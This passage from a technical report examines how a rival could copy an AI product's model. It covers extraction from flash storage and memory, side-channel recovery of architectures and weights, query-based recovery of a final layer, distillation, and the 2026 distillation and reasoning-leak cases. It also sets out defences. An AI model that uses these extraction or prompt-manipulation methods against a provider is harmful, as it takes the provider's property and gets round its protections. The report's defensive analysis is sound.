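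Attackers have several ways around PUFs. Some types produce a response to each of a very large number of challenges, and a machine-learning model can often learn to predict the responses from enough examples. A laboratory can also alter memory cells with an ion beam until one chip's identity matches another's, but it has to repeat the work for every copy.

A rival with the full netlist could more easily remove the identity check and manufacture a chip that is always unlocked. Activation therefore stops a foundry that makes extra chips from the maker's layout, but not a rival that can change the design of version C. An identity is more useful where the rival can't change what checks it. In version A, the maker's server can reject requests from clones, although a rival with its own model and servers wouldn't need the maker's server. In versions B and C, the chip can derive the key to an encrypted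 model file from its own cells. A copy of the file would then be useless in a clone, and the rival would have to extract the unencrypted model from an original device.

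## Extracting the software and the model from a device in hand

A rival who buys a version B device can try to recover its model from storage, from memory while the device is running, or from side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as power use and electromagnetic emissions.

| Where the rival looks | What it can find | Main defences | What the defences leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
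| Storage | Firmware and the model file | Encrypted storage | The device must hold the key and decrypt the file to use it |
| Memory | The decrypted model | Secure boot, trusted execution environments | Bugs in approved software, physical attacks on the processor |
| Side channels | The architecture and some of the weights | Masking, shuffling | Attacks that use more measurements or combine several signals |

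### Files in storage

A typical board stores its firmware and model in a flash memory chip, which a technician can remove and read. If the contents aren't encrypted, the rival can write them to an identical chip on a cloned board.

To reuse the model in a different product, a rival has to find it among the device's other files. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* why this is often easy. Ordinary software on the device is machine instructions, which are hard to interpret, but a model is usually a data file that a separate program, called an inference engine, runs. Most products use one of a few engines, which are mostly open source, and each engine's file format has recognisable markers.

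SafetyCore is a service that Google introduced on Android phones in November 2024. It detects nudity in images so that Google's messaging app can blur them, and it runs on the phone to keep the images private. Guyomard and colleagues searched the service's files, found the model unencrypted, and used it to work out how to alter images so that the detector would misjudge them.

The file stored the model's weights as 8-bit integers, which the group converted back to ordinary numbers with the formula w ≈ s × (q − z). Here q is the stored integer, and s and z are a scale and an offset, also stored in the file. If s is 0.02 and z is 10, a stored 35 becomes 0.5. The result is approximate because the maker rounded the weights when it made the file, but the group saw no significant difference in the model's behaviour. A rival cloning version B could skip this step and run the 4-bit file as it is.

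*Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that search unpacked apps for model files, for example by looking for names that end in .tflite. The models these programs find aren't always trade secrets, because app developers often reuse public ones.

### Encryption and secure boot

A rival can't use an encrypted model file without its key, but the device also needs that key to run the model. If the maker stores the key in the same flash chip as the file, the rival can copy both. A more careful maker keeps the key inside the processor or derives it from physical characteristics unique to the chip. Huang and colleagues say that stealing a model is far from trivial even when the file is on the attacker's own phone, because some developers use their own encryption methods and inference engines.

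The rival could instead try to run its own program on the device and have the processor decrypt the file. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. The processor starts with a small program permanently fixed in the chip, which checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the one after it in the same way. If the rival changes even one byte of the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the device refuses to run it.

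Secure boot needs little computing power. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found it practical even on microcontrollers, the small, slow processors in cheap devices. The survey found that stronger protections, such as masking, took too much computation for these processors.

However, secure boot doesn't stop a rival from reading unencrypted firmware from the flash chip and looking for bugs in it. A bug in a correctly signed program may let the rival take control after the checks have passed. The rival can also interfere with the checks. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented such an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. They briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage, causing an error that gave them full control of the system. They could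 then extract program code, user data and cryptographic keys. The same access would presumably have exposed the driving models.

### Models in memory

Inference engines normally need unencrypted weights, so the device decrypts the model before running it. Guyomard and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the device's software can intercept the model as the engine loads it. This works even if the device downloads the model each time and never stores it. Researchers have built tools that automate the process for Android apps.

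Developers can disguise the model to make this harder. Huang and colleagues describe several methods:

| Method | How it works | Reported result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMO | Transforms the weights and links operations in pairs, so that correct values appear only when both run | Share of weights extracted fell from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| CustomDLCoder | Replaces the model file with generated program code | No model file left to find | The developer has to build the generated code into the app |
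| MMGuard | Makes the model work properly only inside its own app | Worked automatically in 37 of 43 apps | 449 milliseconds longer to start, on average |

With any such disguise, the device still has to compute the original model's answers for its legitimate user, so an attacker who can watch the calculation might be able to reconstruct the model.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the device, including the operating system. If the device decrypts and runs the model only inside the TEE, an attacker who controls the operating system can't read it. But large models need a lot of memory and a neural accelerator, and TEEs usually have little memory and limited access to the accelerator.

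Recent designs have reduced this problem. TZ-LLM, for example, runs a whole language model in a TEE on Arm processors and lets it use the accelerator. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than when the model ran unprotected, and later tokens took 1.3% to 4.9% longer. The maker of version B could probably accept that delay. Integration may be the greater difficulty, since Huang and colleagues report that phones still lack widely adopted software for running models in TEEs.

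Other designs protect only part of the model. NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of the weights in protected hardware and alters the copies of those weights stored outside it, which lowers a stolen model's accuracy to 10%.

Partial protection is riskier if the maker started from a public model, as many do. Some designs disguise the weights and send them to an unprotected accelerator, and the TEE then corrects the results. An attack called ArrowMatch treats each group of weights as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Rescaling the weights changes the arrow's length but not its direction, as when (3, 4) becomes (6, 8). Further training on the maker's data tends to change the direction only slightly. The attacker can therefore match each disguised group to the public group that points almost the same way, and use the match to undo the disguise. A defence proposed alongside ArrowMatch randomises the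 directions, but adds about 46% to the running time.

Makers can choose from many published defences. About half of the defences in the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed dealt with model theft, compared with a quarter of the attacks.

### Recovering the architecture from emissions

A TEE controls which software can read the model, but while the chip runs the model, its power use and the weak electromagnetic field it emits still vary with the calculation. An attacker can hold a small probe over the chip and record the field during one run, producing a recording called a trace.

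A model's architecture is much easier to recover from traces than its weights are. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of models running on the Edge TPU, the accelerator in Google's Coral products. They set out to identify each layer's type, size and other settings, which have 5,530 possible combinations per layer.

A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, so an attacker who prepared reference recordings in advance would need about 30.6 million (5,530²) to cover every combination of two layers. Kurian and colleagues instead identify one layer at a time. Once they know the first layer, they build test models that start with it and vary the second, run them on the device, and keep the closest match. This takes 11,060 comparisons (2 × 5,530) for two layers.

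The method averaged 99.91% accuracy on 18 image-processing models and got every setting right in 14 of them. One of its few mistakes was to count 963 artificial neurons in a layer that had 965. It takes about three hours per layer. A 28-layer model would therefore take three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

The attacker must be able to run other models on the same hardware. Secure boot might prevent this on a finished product, but a development board with the same chip might work instead. Kurian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into a layer that combines several inputs. They didn't test language models.

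Even a perfect result gives the rival an untrained network. This saves some design work, but often not much, because many products use published architectures.

### Recovering weights by correlation

To recover a weight, an attacker guesses its value, predicts how the chip's emissions would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measurements. Attackers commonly assume that the emissions are stronger when the binary number the chip is handling contains more 1s.

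Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight that is 3, 5 or 9. For an input of 3 and a weight of 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1s. The attacker makes the same prediction for each weight and input, then measures the real signal:

| Input | Number of 1s if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 9 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
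| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.995 | −0.93 | 0.24 | |

A correlation of 1 means that the prediction and the signal rise and fall together perfectly, so the weight is almost certainly 3. But if 6 were also possible, the attacker couldn't tell it from 3, because doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. To distinguish them, the attacker has to look at a later step, when the chip adds another product to the result.

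The method works well on a slow chip that does one thing at a time. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used a related method to recover one exact 32-bit weight from a microcontroller. They recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the chip's power use depended on the data. After that, 263 traces of the target network were enough to recover the weight every time. However, the network had only 67 weights, and they recovered just the first. They also recorded the traces with known weights on the same board they later attacked.

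Graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations at once, and each adds noise to the measurement of the others. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Orin Nano, they report extracting 316 parameters from the first layer, using up to 3 million traces. Recording the traces on the older board took ten days, and calculating each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes. The network had random weights instead of trained ones.

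Nvidia's newer GPUs also have tensor cores, circuits specialised in multiplying blocks of numbers. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on these cores. A tensor core uses the same weight with many inputs at once, so they predicted the combined signal of all those calculations. The attack needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average (the paper gives both figures). For one weight, about 10,000 traces were enough when they combined three such signals.

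Each result in this network depended on four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The group set three of the four inputs to zero, so the result depended on only one weight, which has 256 possible values. This doesn't work on a language model, because the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set to zero.

The group also tried to detect the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model about as large as version B's, from a metre away through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights in a set of eight and had 5,106 candidates for the last. After 2 million traces, they ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. This shows that some information escapes even at that distance, but they say the attack is not yet practical.

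### Why a whole model is harder to recover than a key

Engineers developed correlation analysis to steal encryption keys, and it works very well for that. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examines why it works less well on neural networks. Three of its authors had also worked on *BarraCUDA*.

To their knowledge, nobody had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, which runs the model itself instead of relying on a server. Earlier attacks usually stopped after a layer or two or used toy models, and some gave the attacker the correct values of the preceding weights. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full models from AI accelerators. Both claims can be true if NNLeak's models were small or simple.

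Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who already knows the architecture and can measure the signal with no noise at all. For the neural networks, they counted an attack as successful if the copy was about as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Size | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | 1 | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
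| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are similar in size, so the greater difficulty of ResNet-18 seems to come from its depth. The group concludes that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. It based this on only three networks, one of which it never fully extracted. But the number of traces also rose with depth within VGG-11, from 500 for the second layer to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

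One cause is rounding. The networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are less precise when they are large. Between 8 and 16, the available values are about 0.0078 apart. If the chip's running sum is 8 and the next product is either 0.010 or 0.011, both sums round to 8.0078, so the two candidate weights produce the same signal. As the chip adds more products, the sum tends to grow and such ties become more common. For weights late in a long sum, neighbouring candidates gave the same sum for nearly every input.

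The other cause is that the data lacks the variety an attacker needs to tell candidate weights apart. A cipher scrambles its input so thoroughly that even slightly different messages soon look unrelated, whereas an image classifier discards the differences between two pictures of a cat so that both get the same label. Variety therefore decreases in deeper layers. Some values there are always zero, and multiplying by zero gives the same result whatever the weight is.

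The group increased the variety by using realistic images instead of random pixels. An image network applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, so they also chose the position with the most varied data for each weight. Without this step, they couldn't extract VGG-11 even with 40,000 traces.

An inexact copy can also be good enough, because a slightly wrong weight often gives the same rounded result, and a weight that is always multiplied by zero has no effect on the answer. Even 150,000 noise-free traces didn't reveal every weight of the small classifier exactly, but 5,000 were enough to produce a copy that matched the original's 84.45% accuracy. A rival who wants a functional equivalent therefore needs far less information than one who wants an exact clone.

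Noise was the greatest obstacle. At a noise level of 4 in the simulation's units, the small classifier required about 200,000 traces, up from 5,000. At a level of 8 it required about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 weren't enough. The group estimates that the real measurements in *BarraCUDA* had a noise level of about 850.

At that level, they simulated an attack on a trained image network with 12.24 million traces. They recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second, although Horvath and colleagues had expected in *BarraCUDA* that deeper layers would not need more traces. In a simulation closer to the original experiment, with random weights and the correct earlier values supplied, the figures were 85.76% and 76.39%. So *BarraCUDA* showed that the GPU leaks information about a model's weights, but not that an attacker could use the leak to copy a trained model.

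These results don't prove that full recovery is impossible. The noise estimate applies to one kind of board and one measuring setup, and a slower chip may be much less noisy. Qaiss and colleagues expect full extraction to require new methods, not just better equipment and more traces. They didn't test integer arithmetic, which might be easier to attack.

Recovering only part of a model can still save a rival some work. The group kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took substantially less training data than training the whole model from scratch.

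### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits a secret value into random parts. To multiply an input by a weight of 5, the chip might multiply it by 12 and by −7 and then add the results. The next time, it might use 31 and −26. An attacker can't learn anything about the 5 from the signal of either part alone, but can combine the signals from both, although this usually takes many more traces. Masking also requires the chip to do at least twice as many multiplications.

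Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. If a chip does nine multiplications in a random order, the one the attacker wants is in any given position only a ninth of the time, so the correlation there is about nine times weaker. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the square of that factor, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many. Shuffling the order of layers or adding dummy operations can also make it harder to recover the model's architecture.

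Both methods slow the device down. For a large model on a GPU, noise and the network's depth may already protect the weights well enough that a maker would do better to spend its effort on secure boot and key storage. Masking makes more sense for the encryption key that protects the model file, because a key is short and correlation analysis can recover one from few traces.

### Versions A and B

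In version A, the rival can extract the firmware and learn how the device formats its requests and identifies itself to the server. It may find a small model, such as one that recognises a spoken wake word. The rival would have to either imitate the main model by collecting its answers or steal it from the maker's data centre.

The outcome for version B depends mostly on how careful the maker was. If the 0.5 GB model file is unencrypted, copying it takes minutes, and it will run on the cloned board because the chips are the same. If the file is encrypted but the device has no working secure boot, the rival can probably copy the decrypted model from memory. If the maker combined secure boot, a key inside the processor and a TEE, the rival has to find a bug or attack the processor physically.

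Recovering all the weights from emissions would be a last resort. At the six minutes per weight reported in *BarraCUDA*, 1 billion weights would take one machine about 11,000 years. The time might fall to about five years for 4-bit weights, which have only 16 possible values, compared with the 35,330 that *BarraCUDA* tested, and the rival could divide the work among many machines. But more machines wouldn't solve the problems of noise and depth. If Version B's model resembles Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 blocks with several layers of weights in each, it is far deeper than the classifier in the simulations.

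The rival needs to extract the model from only one device. Even if every device has its own encryption key, the decrypted model is the same in all of them, so the rival can copy it into any number of clones.

The maker can prepare for this by adding a watermark, a slight change to the weights that makes the model respond to certain inputs in a way that identifies its owner. A tool called THEMIS marked the models in 327 of 403 Android apps, according to Huang and colleagues. The mark can reduce the model's accuracy, by up to 12.76 percentage points when the tool has no labelled data. It also doesn't stop anyone from using the stolen model, and a rival may be able to hide it by converting the model to another format or altering its inputs and outputs.

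## Copying a model through its answers

Version A's main model runs on the maker's servers, so the rival has no file to copy or chip to probe. It can still send the model questions and record the answers. These reveal hardly any of a large language model's weights, although a few answers are enough to reveal every weight of a very simple model. But the rival can use the answers to train its own model to behave similarly.

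### Solving for the weights

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. With d inputs it has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each answer supplies one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a model has two inputs and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The rival sets both inputs to 0 and gets 4, which is the bias b. The inputs (1, 0) give 7, so w₁ is 3, and the inputs (0, 1) give 2, so w₂ is −2. After three queries the rival has an exact copy. Three queries are enough only if they give independent equations. Using (2, 0) instead of (0, 1) would have given w₁ again and left w₂ unknown.

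Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that this worked against commercial prediction services. Many of them offered logistic regression, which turns the linear sum s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). An attacker who sees p can calculate s = ln(p / (1 − p)) and then solve for the weights as before. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", each answer contains much less information, so the attacker needs many more queries.

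A language model has billions of weights in many layers, with non-linear steps in between, so its weights can't be found by solving a short list of equations. In 2024, however, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of some models that OpenAI was selling access to. This layer multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a matrix, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far fewer internal numbers than tokens, which restricts the combinations of scores that can occur.

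Suppose a model has two internal numbers and three tokens, and the third token's score is always the sum of the other two. It might produce the scores (2, 3, 5) for one question and (4, 1, 5) for another. After enough questions, an observer would notice that two numbers determine all three scores, and so learn that the model has two internal numbers. The same kind of calculation recovers W, except that the observer can't tell how the internal numbers have been mixed together.

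OpenAI's service reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to work out the scores of all tokens. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of two small, older models, Ada and Babbage, whose internal representations were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack, and OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities. The attack revealed a design detail but none of the earlier layers, so it did not give a rival a model it could run.

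### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different architecture.

If the teacher reveals its probabilities, training adjusts the student to minimise

Loss = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

for each token of text, where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two agree completely. Suppose the text so far is "The camera saw a". The teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

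A rival usually gets only text. If the teacher writes "cat", the loss is −ln q(cat), or about 0.69 for this student. Averaged over infinitely many samples, this loss is also lowest when the student matches the teacher, but a single sample doesn't show that "dog" was a reasonable alternative. To estimate the 10% for "fox" with a standard error of one percentage point, the rival would need about 900 samples of the same sentence. In practice, the student learns from many similar sentences, so the rival doesn't need to sample each one 900 times.

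Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is now commonly used to create synthetic training data, which differs from the form Google researchers developed in 2015 for images and speech. The teacher's text can include its reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering. *ReAD* (2026) compares three kinds of training material (answers alone, reasoning with answers, and probabilities) at budgets such as 20, 80 and 150 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost $200 to $1,500. *BRIDGE* (2025) treats calls to the teacher as the scarce resource and looks for the best student a rival can train with at most B calls.

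### How much the student learns

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its R1 model had generated. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about 20 times larger. But DeepSeek could read R1's full reasoning, which a rival querying a closed service normally can't.

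A student can also improve on what it copied. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. In their tests of small models on three sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

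Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to do different things. Distillation heavily penalises the student for ruling out anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its guesses widely. It becomes more likely to get a problem right at least once in many attempts, but it also makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful approaches more common. A rival with enough computing power can therefore start from the teacher's answers and do the reinforcement learning itself, if a program can check whether an answer is right.

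DeepSeek had found the opposite for its 32-billion-parameter model, where distillation did much better than reinforcement learning alone. The difference may be due to the teacher models, since DeepSeek's R1 was far more capable than its students, while most of Javaheri and colleagues' student models learned from a 14-billion-parameter model.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that consults a stronger model while working on long tasks and later takes a test without help. These were the scores when the researchers changed one part of the training at a time:

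| Training | Score without help |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.8 |
| Student copies the responses it gave after consulting the teacher | 55.4 |
| Student learns only from its own unassisted successes | 52.1 |
| Student consults the teacher but skips the distillation step | 47.5 |

Consulting the teacher thus added 7.7 points over the student's own successes, though copying its responses outright was less effective than another way of using it. On outside programming tests, a student with 9 billion parameters scored 30.3, and a model of the same generation with 35 billion parameters scored 30.6. This result shows that the training can make up for size, but it doesn't show that the student caught up with its teacher, because the larger model wasn't the teacher.

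The student's performance depends partly on the number of answers and the computing power available, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also depends on the questions. A student trained only on answers about cooking gets no information about how the teacher handles tax law. If the rival leaves the teacher's refusals out of the training data, the student won't learn to refuse, which is one reason AI companies treat distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

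### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, in a memo to a US House committee that Mahmood summarises in written testimony. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three companies that it said had used its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

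| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

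When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also had a commercial interest in the outcome and used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

Anthropic gave larger numbers in its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

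Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which the White House science office accused groups, mostly based in China, of such campaigns. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

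Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are also far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models, although Anthropic could see only the traffic to Claude.

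The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted earlier allegations in 2025.

Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN report, quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them unfounded and credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. In May, Fudan University (2026) had objected that the US was presenting a widely accepted industry technique as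 theft. AI companies do routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model through false accounts and against its terms of service. Whether that is also unlawful is a separate question.

Independent reporting supports part of the US case. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that in November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which showed developers using American models' outputs to train domestic ones. The practice is common, but how much of any particular model's ability comes from it is still unknown. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that its Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5, a model the agencies say it was distilled from.

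### Leaks of hidden reasoning

AI companies now hide most of their models' reasoning traces and show customers a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to get around this in July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by the time it fully stopped the campaign on 28 July. It linked a core group of these users to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link.

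Another leak came to light in October. Xint, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, had found one in compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the flaw let Xint extract raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's most advanced models. It worked by letting traces move from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper, according to Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*. Xint says that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October. The discovery shows that the traces were exposed, but not that any rival collected them this way.

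OpenAI reported on its countermeasures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Whether hiding the reasoning stops distillation depends on how much of it the summaries reveal. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on rough reconstructions of the reasoning, made from the summaries and answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return to any customer. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the real traces. OpenAI found that students trained on exact traces still did better than those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The two experiments aren't directly comparable,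 because OpenAI's students learned coding and defensive security work, while Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics on a student with 3 billion parameters. Hiding the reasoning may protect some skills better than others.

Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts ordinary customers. They pay for reasoning they can't read, and Earendil complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that they also can't take a full record of their work to another provider. O'Shei adds that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so hiding it can delay someone who needs to stop the agent.

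### Checking accounts and monitoring queries

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access through networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened checks on its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which such networks abused most. Honest students and researchers therefore have to prove more about themselves. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba came after the checks were tightened, so the checks didn't keep determined rivals out, though part of the increase may be due to better detection.

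Providers monitor for patterns across many queries. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 exchanges a day on each of its roughly 3,500 accounts, a volume that is easy to notice. The users in OpenAI's July case each sent about four suspicious prompts over two days. No limit on individual accounts would catch that, and OpenAI took four weeks from the first activity to end the campaign. Monitoring also can't detect a rival buying conversations from other customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to stop.

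Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 23,750 distiller accounts and 49,875 ordinary ones.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. Refusing to answer questions in one dangerous field does less damage. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity answers reportedly defeated one attempt to copy that skill, but they also hindered security professionals with legitimate questions.

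### Spoiled answers, watermarks and fingerprints

A provider can also alter every answer to make it less useful for training. One method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's choice of words in ways meant to mislead a student. Javaheri and colleagues tried it at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse at first but had almost caught up after reinforcement learning. The highest strength did lasting harm to the student, but only because the teacher had become so bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

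Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Distillation Game*. Student models trained mainly on the most valuable examples recovered substantially more ability from protected teacher models than earlier tests had suggested. The researchers also propose a defence that needs much less computation and degrades the teacher's reasoning less, but they still consider strong distillation difficult to stop.

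Output watermarks can provide evidence of copying but don't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each position in the text, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 from the favoured half, give or take 16. A text with 600 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

A student trained on such text may pick up a weak version of the pattern. If it uses favoured tokens 51% of the time, the maker would need about 90,000 tokens of its output for the count to be six standard deviations above chance. Rephrasing the answers before training can remove the pattern. A strong watermark restricts the model's wording and can make its answers worse, though readers would hardly notice a mild one. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues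 (2026) try to combine both approaches by rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that it is less useful for training and carries a watermark.

Model fingerprints are sets of questions to which a model gives unusual answers. Suppose unrelated models match the original on about 5 out of 100 such questions and a suspect matches on 30. That would be very unlikely by chance, but it wouldn't prove that the suspect's maker had run a distillation campaign, because text written by popular models is common on the web and ends up in other models' training data. Fingerprints are better at detecting copied weights, since a direct copy should match nearly every time. They don't make the service worse for ordinary users, because the provider doesn't have to change the model's answers.

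### What this gives a rival for version A

To distil version A's model, the rival could buy devices and ask them questions. It would get only final answers, without probabilities or reasoning. If a household normally makes 20 requests a day, the rival could collect a million answers from 1,000 devices in 50 days without any device looking unusually busy. At $100 each, the devices would cost $100,000. The maker could still notice that the devices all received questions about the same subjects or connected from the same place, and block them by their identities.

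Buying answers from a commercial model would usually be cheaper than collecting them from the device. A million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $5,000 at $10 per million tokens. The rival could spend even less by starting from a model whose weights are public and collecting only enough of the device's answers to copy its style and its handling of particular requests. If the maker rents a commercial model, the rival may be able to rent the same one and skip the training.

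A speaker that answers household questions uses a small part of what a large model can do, so a student could be good enough for the product while remaining well behind its teacher in general. But the answers don't contain the rest of the maker's server software, so the rival would have to build its own, including a search index, links to other services and records of each customer's preferences. To keep up, it would also have to repeat some of the training whenever the maker improved its model.

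## Manufacturing the copied chip

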